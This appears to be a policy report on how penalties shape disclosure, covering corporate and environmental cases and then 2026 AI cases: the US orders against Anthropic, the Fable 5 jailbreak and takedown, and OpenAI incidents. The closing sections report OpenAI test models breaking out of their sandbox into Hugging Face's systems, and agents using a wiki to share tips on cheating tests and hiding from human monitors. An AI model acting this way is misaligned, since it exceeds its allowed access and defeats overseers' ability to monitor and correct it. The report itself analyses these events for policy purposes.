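The effect also depends on who pays for accidents. Polinsky and Shavell get the same results when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, the two disclosure rules are equivalent. Customers who know they will be compensated have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the firm gains nothing by hiding the risk. This argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the developer could pay.

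### Forecasts after shareholder suits

Shareholders often sue an American company when its share price falls and they believe its managers misled them. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined firms involved in 827 class actions of this kind filed between 1996 and 2005. It found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued, especially the kind for which they could later be held responsible. They did so even though many of the lawsuits complained that managers had warned investors too late, and even though a 1995 law had given forecasts extra legal protection.

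In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'* (2009), Michelle Lowry accepted that companies that were sued began issuing fewer and less precise forecasts, but questioned what we can learn from the change. Such companies have usually just had a bad year, and they may forecast less because they can't predict what will happen.

Studying changes in the law avoids this problem, since states do not pass laws in response to one company's poor results. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* studies state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. After these laws took effect, companies issued more earnings forecasts, made more voluntary filings and wrote longer discussions of their results. The increase came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of such lawsuits.

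By contrast, James Naughton and colleagues found in 2019 that foreign companies traded in the United States disclosed less, including less bad news, after a Supreme Court ruling reduced their exposure to shareholder suits. The threat of a lawsuit can apparently make a company disclose more or less, perhaps depending on whether it expects trouble for speaking or for staying silent.

Forecasts are also an imperfect guide to safety information. A forecast can turn out wrong even if the manager was honest, so honest managers also have a reason to stay silent. A developer's promises about future safeguards carry a similar risk, but a test result describes something that has already happened.

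### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain software to screen job candidates have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers' websites, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* had found published results from only five companies soon after the law took effect.

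These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that a recruiter still makes the real choice, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which of the three is true.

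Auditors of hiring software divide the rate at which it selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. Many people treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the audits that employers did post reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may be fairer than critics believe, but we would expect the same pattern if employers with bad results kept them private.

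New York State's comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

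Employers therefore had little enforcement to remember, so a past crackdown can't explain why they didn't post audits. More likely, they feared that a bad audit could help a rejected applicant sue under older discrimination laws, while posting nothing risked a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Since violations were so unlikely to be discovered, even a modest fear of lawsuits would keep an employer from posting.

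The city has promised to improve enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it only penalizes employers for flaws in the audits they post, employers that post none will have another reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

### Research on children at Meta

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave Congress and journalists internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In the hearings and lawsuits that followed, critics used the company's own findings against it.

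Four current and former employees later alleged that Meta had responded by restricting research. The *Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that they had given Congress documents about a policy change Meta made about six weeks after the leaks, covering research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment. According to the documents, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might protect their communications, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, also said that a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality service.

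Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of studies suggests that research continued, but it doesn't show which questions researchers avoided or how plainly they wrote. The privacy rules could explain why Meta deleted an interview, but not why it advised researchers to use vaguer words.

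It is also unclear how much the leaks changed Meta's research practices. School districts suing Meta allege that it had already abandoned a study in 2020, after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says the study's method was flawed. If the school districts are right, the company was avoiding unwelcome research before Haugen's leaks, which may mainly have made the practice more formal.

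Still, the alleged advice would make sense for a company that had been hurt by leaks of its own documents, because vague wording makes the next leak less damaging. But vague wording does nothing for the children using a product, and it can hide a problem from the company's executives, who read the same reports.

### Plants that reported themselves

Coors's experience and others like it helped persuade the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to adopt its Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic audits can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, fixes it, normally within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another. It may still have to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations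 under it between 1997 and 2003.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report themselves if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Not every study of the program has found this link, but the reporting threshold predicts it, since a recent inspection should make a plant's managers think discovery is more likely.

Plants that reported their own violations seem to have improved afterward. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared them with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The sample included 688 plants that reported themselves and more than 19,000 that did not. The study measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, at plants required to report them.

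After plants reported themselves, their accidental releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison plants, or about 0.35 fewer releases per plant each year, against an earlier average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected these plants 17% less often, although the EPA had never promised this.

Accidental releases clearly fell only at plants with clean records, where they dropped by 23%. The 7% drop at plants with recent violations was not statistically significant. Regulators did not reduce inspections at these plants, so they were apparently not misled by self-reports from plants that had trouble complying. A later version of the research, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also concludes that plants that reported themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

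The comparison can't prove that reporting caused the improvement, because a new manager who wanted to clean up a plant might both report an old violation and replace leaking tanks. It probably helps that the plants chose to take part. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short said that audits don't help when regulators impose them as part of a settlement, because coercion leads firms to try to outwit regulators rather than be honest with them.

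The violations companies reported were mostly minor. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of them concerned paperwork, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 reported violations came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Even without the discount, the fines would have been smaller than in ordinary cases.

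Some of this difference arises because the policy excludes serious harm. But it also fits the theory, because firms benefit from having a small fine waived, while a serious violation can bring lawsuits that the EPA cannot prevent. Still, the agency's inspector general found that its screening of reports might miss signs of crimes or imminent hazards, according to the National Law Review.

### Pilots who report their mistakes

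In December 1974 an airline crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident.

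Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports. This shows that many people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and get something in return. We can't work out from the number of reports how many accidents the program has prevented, since that number also rises when people become more willing to report. Toffel and Short note that, almost thirty years after the program began, government auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating its effectiveness.

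Most of the reports come from individuals, who can lose their licenses but rarely have a product to protect. An engineer at an AI company could probably use a similar channel to report a near miss. The company would still worry that a customer or competitor might recognize the incident, because with so few frontier developers, removing its name hardly hides whose model was involved.

### Why some firms report and others go quiet

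The plants and Meta differ mainly in how outsiders find faults. An EPA inspector can discover a leaking tank whether or not the plant has looked for leaks, so not looking does little to protect its managers. Meta's critics relied heavily on Meta's own research. Having fewer files looks safer to a company when the evidence against it comes mostly from those files.

Suppose a fault costs a company 100 if outsiders find it, and that testing for the fault costs 5 and fixing it costs 10. If inspectors would find 30% of such faults on their own, a company that doesn't test loses 30 on average, while one that tests and fixes the fault before they arrive pays only 15. But if outsiders can learn of the fault only from the company's own test report, a company that doesn't test loses nothing. One that tests and fixes the fault still pays 15, and it also faces perhaps a 20% chance that the report will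 surface in a lawsuit about the period before the repair. That risk raises its expected cost to 35, so a company that cares only about profit would choose not to test.

The plants and the pilots also received protection in return for their reports, on terms an authority had announced in advance. Employers in New York got no such protection for posting a bad audit, and investors can quote a company's published forecast in court.

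Other firms can therefore draw different lessons from a crackdown depending on how it began. Competitors have a reason to look for the same problem in their own products if an inspection or outside test revealed it, but a reason to look less if the company reported the problem itself and was punished anyway, as Coors was. How governments treat developers that disclose AI incidents, as some developers did in 2026, may affect whether firms look for problems more than the size of any fine does.

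A frontier developer gains little by hiding a jailbreak, because jailbreaks of released models tend to become public quickly. For dangerous abilities in unreleased models, a developer's position is more like Meta's than a chemical plant's. A harsher penalty would then discourage tests for those abilities more than it would encourage repairs, unless someone outside the company could also examine the model.

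## The US orders against Anthropic in 2026 and how AI developers responded

The US government took two major actions against Anthropic in 2026. In February and March it penalized the company for refusing to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. In June it issued an order that led Anthropic to take two new models offline, after another company reported a weakness in their safeguards. These actions are the most direct evidence of how frontier developers respond to a crackdown, though both involve the same company and administration.

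### The supply chain risk label

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how the relationship broke down. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

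On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

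Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the label under the first law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the label under the second law while it considered the case |
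| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first label and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second label by two votes to one |

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the second label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

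### What the two sides said about the label

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found no support for this. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized it in public.

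The appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

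The past refusals deserve more or less weight depending on which version of Claude was involved. In the incident the government stressed in San Francisco, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. For the version built for national security users, the two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

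That does not fully answer the Pentagon's concern. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander who has to worry about a contract dispute during a war has a real problem, even if the software keeps running.

### A penalty for keeping a restriction

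In nearly all the earlier cases, a company could reduce its risk of a penalty by being more careful. Here Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by giving up a safety restriction, so the memory of this crackdown encourages developers to be less careful.

Suppose a restriction costs a developer $10 million a year in lost sales but prevents misuse that would cost it an average of $15 million a year. The developer keeps the restriction. If it comes to believe that keeping the restriction also carries a 1 in 20 chance each year of a government action that would cost it $200 million, the restriction's expected cost rises to $20 million a year, and a developer that cares only about profit drops it. Such a developer will keep fewer restrictions the more vividly it remembers the crackdown.

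Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and losing that customer would have been an ordinary business loss. The government's measures went much further. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April, the appeals court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

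Other developers could draw different lessons depending on which court they believe. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic got into trouble because of its restrictions, and a competitor can avoid the same trouble by not adopting similar ones. If Lin is right, Anthropic got into trouble mainly for talking about its restrictions, and a competitor might keep similar ones as long as it never criticizes the government. The second lesson does less damage to safety, but it would still deprive the public of warnings from people who understand the technology. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate about the risks of frontier AI.

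OpenAI's deal came so soon after the label that the two sides had probably negotiated most of it beforehand, which makes it weak evidence of general deterrence. Hegseth had also told Anthropic on February 24 that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The deal is clearer evidence that a customer can get around one developer's restriction by turning to another, much as borrowers found other lenders when large banks gave up insured mortgages. The deal may have included its own protections. Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its contract.

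The label failed to deter Anthropic itself, which kept both restrictions, sued, and still defended them after losing in September. The March injunction made this easier by limiting the immediate damage, and the company told the court that dropping the restrictions would erode its founding purpose. A developer with fewer other customers or weaker convictions might have given in.

### Three days of Fable 5

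Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 that its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security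 threat without giving details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

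A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". According to this person, the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated finding. If this account is right, the government was punishing Anthropic's response more than the flaw itself, which would teach other developers to pause a model when officials ask.

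Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases, because no known safeguard resists every jailbreak.

Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Amazon's researchers had obtained code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every other model that Anthropic tested could produce it too. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said that AI models need to help people defend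 software in exactly this way.

These tests are strong evidence that the reported results were not dangerous by themselves, but Anthropic chose and ran them. They also cannot rule out that a more skilled attacker could have used the same weakness to get more from Fable 5 than from a weaker model. Accounts of what officials and Anthropic said to each other on June 12 come mostly from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side.

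A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release, and that the government had not objected. If so, telling officials in advance did not protect Anthropic three days later, and a safe harbor works only if companies can rely on its protection.

### Which changes made the models safer

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed or promised after the order and shows that many of these measures extended work already under way.

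| Change after the order | What already existed | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Other classifiers, which are small AI systems that block dangerous requests | Small, if weaker models can do the same things |
| More harmless requests refused | A wider safety margin than in any earlier release | A cost of the new classifier, and a burden on people defending software |
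| A team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock | Monitoring for misuse and 30-day storage of customer data | Useful if it speeds up repairs |
| Earlier government access to models and safeguards | Nearly two years of testing with the government before releases | Potentially large, if testers can find serious flaws |
| Staff and computing power for joint testing | Thousands of hours of tests by governments, contractors and staff | Potentially large, for the same reason |
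| A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks | No agreed standard | Indirect, through better decisions about what to fix first |

The classifier is the clearest response to the order, since it targets the technique in Amazon's report and Anthropic trained it within 18 days. By Anthropic's own account, though, it did little for safety. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the classifier may barely hinder an attacker.

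The classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose customers send 10 million such requests a day, and the classifier wrongly blocks another 0.5%, or 50,000. If 100 attackers a day tried the reported technique, the classifier would stop 99 of them. This might be a good trade if those attackers could get the same help nowhere else, but not if a free model would give it to them. The classifier therefore seems to have mainly satisfied the government, unless officials knew of a danger they did not disclose.

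Monitoring jailbreak reports around the clock is more likely to reduce risk. It helps with jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, and a serious one could do a lot of damage over a weekend. Anthropic also began inviting outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. This improves safety and gives researchers a reason to contact the company before they contact the White House.

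Government testing before release could reduce risk the most, because officials can look for dangers that a developer might prefer not to find. The testing also satisfies the regulator, which can conflict with reducing risk if a developer assigns its best staff to whatever officials worry about that month. Anthropic presents these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to say how much the order added.

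Anthropic made some of its largest investments in safeguards before the order. In the month before it launched its new model, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The February dispute may have made the company more careful, but the model's abilities were enough reason to add the staff.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and scores a jailbreak on four questions:

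- How far beyond existing tools does it take an attacker?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

A jailbreak would score high if it works on the first try, helps with many kinds of attack and is already online, and low if it unlocks a single task that weaker models can also do. Anthropic promises to start putting defenses in place as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids.

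Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks could reduce the uncertainty that made the June order so hard to learn from. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and the government had no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic proposed the scale as a voluntary standard, and it would help only if the government also used it.

Anthropic proposed the scale and would also have benefited from it. The jailbreak in Amazon's report, as Anthropic described it, would have scored low on at least the first two questions, giving the government less reason to intervene. Amazon helped draft the scale, which makes it somewhat more credible, since Amazon had thought the jailbreak serious enough to report.

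A less obvious weakness is that the first question compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available. As competitors release more capable models, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though an attacker can do just as much harm with it. Developers could then all become less careful without breaking the standard. A fixed limit, such as the discharge limits in a paper mill's permit, avoids this problem but is much harder to set for AI.

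### What other developers did

The most likely example of general deterrence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which went first to about 20 approved partners. OpenAI reportedly used 700,000 GPU hours to test it (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the testing cost about $2.1 million. That is a lot of testing but a small expense for a frontier developer, though the estimate excludes the cost of the staff who designed the tests and studied the results.

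OpenAI had an obvious reason to be careful after a competitor lost its newest product overnight, but staged releases were already common for models with strong cyber abilities. In April, Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access for defensive work. OpenAI might have planned a similar release for GPT-5.6 even before June 12.

The testing is just as hard to attribute to the order. With 10,000 chips, OpenAI could have completed 700,000 GPU hours of testing in about three days, so it could have added all of the testing after the order. It could also have planned the testing months ahead. An internal release plan dated before June 12 would be much better evidence than the timing of the release. OpenAI's later safety measures are even harder to attribute to the order, because the company had its own containment failures in 2026.

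A third possible cause is the executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the export controls. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order, and some of its later promises, such as taking part in the clearinghouse, follow directly from the order. Both companies therefore would have had reasons to work more closely with the government on testing even if nobody had found the jailbreak.

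Officials also disagreed about what developers had to do. The White House denied that companies need its permission to release a model, but an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Another person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House.

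An informal requirement like this can make developers cautious, since the safest course is to ask first. It can also make them less open. The official said other models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A developer that expects trouble if its model crosses that bar has a reason to avoid tests that would show it has, or to say less about the results. Anthropic had described its model's cyber abilities very openly, and a competitor might decide that this was a mistake.

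Other developers could also learn less from the June order than from Italy's order against ChatGPT, which had published conditions. Anthropic worked out its changes in private with officials, so other developers learned about them largely from Anthropic and the press. They could see that a jailbreak might lead to a shutdown, but not how good their own safeguards would have to be to avoid being shut down.

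Dilmé and Garrett's model implies that a single letter gives developers little reason to expect another. But Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access, as well as staff and computing power, which would make the next model easier to investigate. Developers therefore have some reason to expect more intervention, even though the June order lasted less than three weeks.

Executives responded by calling for formal rules. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic had just gone 18 days without its newest product, so the request served its own interests, but clear rules would help other developers too.

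### Investors and contractors in the fall

By October Anthropic was telling potential shareholders about the two disputes. Its prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the filing's risks.

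Anthropic's IPO filing warned that the company's position on AI safety could itself lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This was unusual because companies normally warn investors that they might be penalized for being unsafe. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the wording does not show how worried Anthropic's managers were. But the warning will remain on file after the people involved have left, and it gives future shareholders a reason to ask whether a safety restriction is worth the political risk.

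The September ruling may have the widest effect, because it applies to companies that have never trained a frontier model. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. Anthropic likewise warns in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court lets the ruling stand, a contractor that wants to restrict how the military uses its AI will have to weigh that risk before signing, and may leave the restriction out of its first draft.

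## Reported AI incidents of 2026 and the investigations that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. Other developers could then watch how governments treated a company that had admitted to such an incident.

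OpenAI's admission is weak evidence of its willingness to report faults, because others would probably have found out anyway. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, and a company that expects discovery gains little by staying silent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, but three days later Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry had demanded more details.

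OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was a better test of its openness. In it, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Such an admission can help anyone trying to prove negligence, and OpenAI published it on August 26, two days after Alabama had subpoenaed its records. But the company had promised a report in July, and investigators might have found the same facts in the records.

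### What SB 53 required

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but does not require them to tell the public about the incident.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

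KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to make its models deceive it. They think the requirement that an incident increase catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the breach to any of the three states.

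Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, even though reports are meant to produce that information. A developer that investigates less may therefore find fewer incidents it has to report.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

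SB 53 also penalizes developers that break their own published frameworks or mislead people about whether they have followed them. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

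OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed.

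Other developers therefore still don't know how strictly California will interpret a loosely worded promise. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework still covers its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

Separating the two could make the company's legal commitments easier to check. It might also let OpenAI argue that California cannot enforce promises that appear only in the older document. The complaint gave OpenAI a reason to make this change, but so did the EU's approaching enforcement date.

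### Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could do so safely. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, but Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* notes that they did not announce a lawsuit.

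A voluntary disclosure can quickly become part of a legal demand. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added to its public statement that its review was finding a small number of cases in which models had used exposed login details at other services. Six days later, the attorneys general quoted that passage in their letter and told OpenAI to preserve everything related to such cases, as well as any records of concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. A careful company is likely to have more records of that second kind than a careless one.

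Silence would not have fully protected OpenAI, although a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that the company had said too much. The attorneys general also relied on press reports based on accounts from people familiar with OpenAI's practices, and their demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers makes concealment even riskier.

The attorneys general's request to stop the tests is harder to judge. One test had just harmed another company, so they had good reason to want better controls before testing continued. But a long halt would leave both OpenAI and the government knowing less about what new models can do.

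Alabama went further on August 24 by issuing a subpoena. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

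Bonta has more influence over OpenAI than most state officials. In 2025 he signed a binding agreement that let the company restructure in return for security commitments, including a committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. By February 2026 he was also building his office's AI expertise, as The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, investment in such expertise gives developers a reason to expect more enforcement.

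Governments would probably have investigated OpenAI even if it had said nothing, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public, and none of these early steps was a fine. It is therefore hard to say that governments punished OpenAI for disclosing the breach. The best evidence that disclosure has a downside is how the letter used OpenAI's own statements. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

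### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

While states were investigating the breach, OpenAI kept quiet about another incident. Its agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behavior from human monitors. Outside researchers published a report on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

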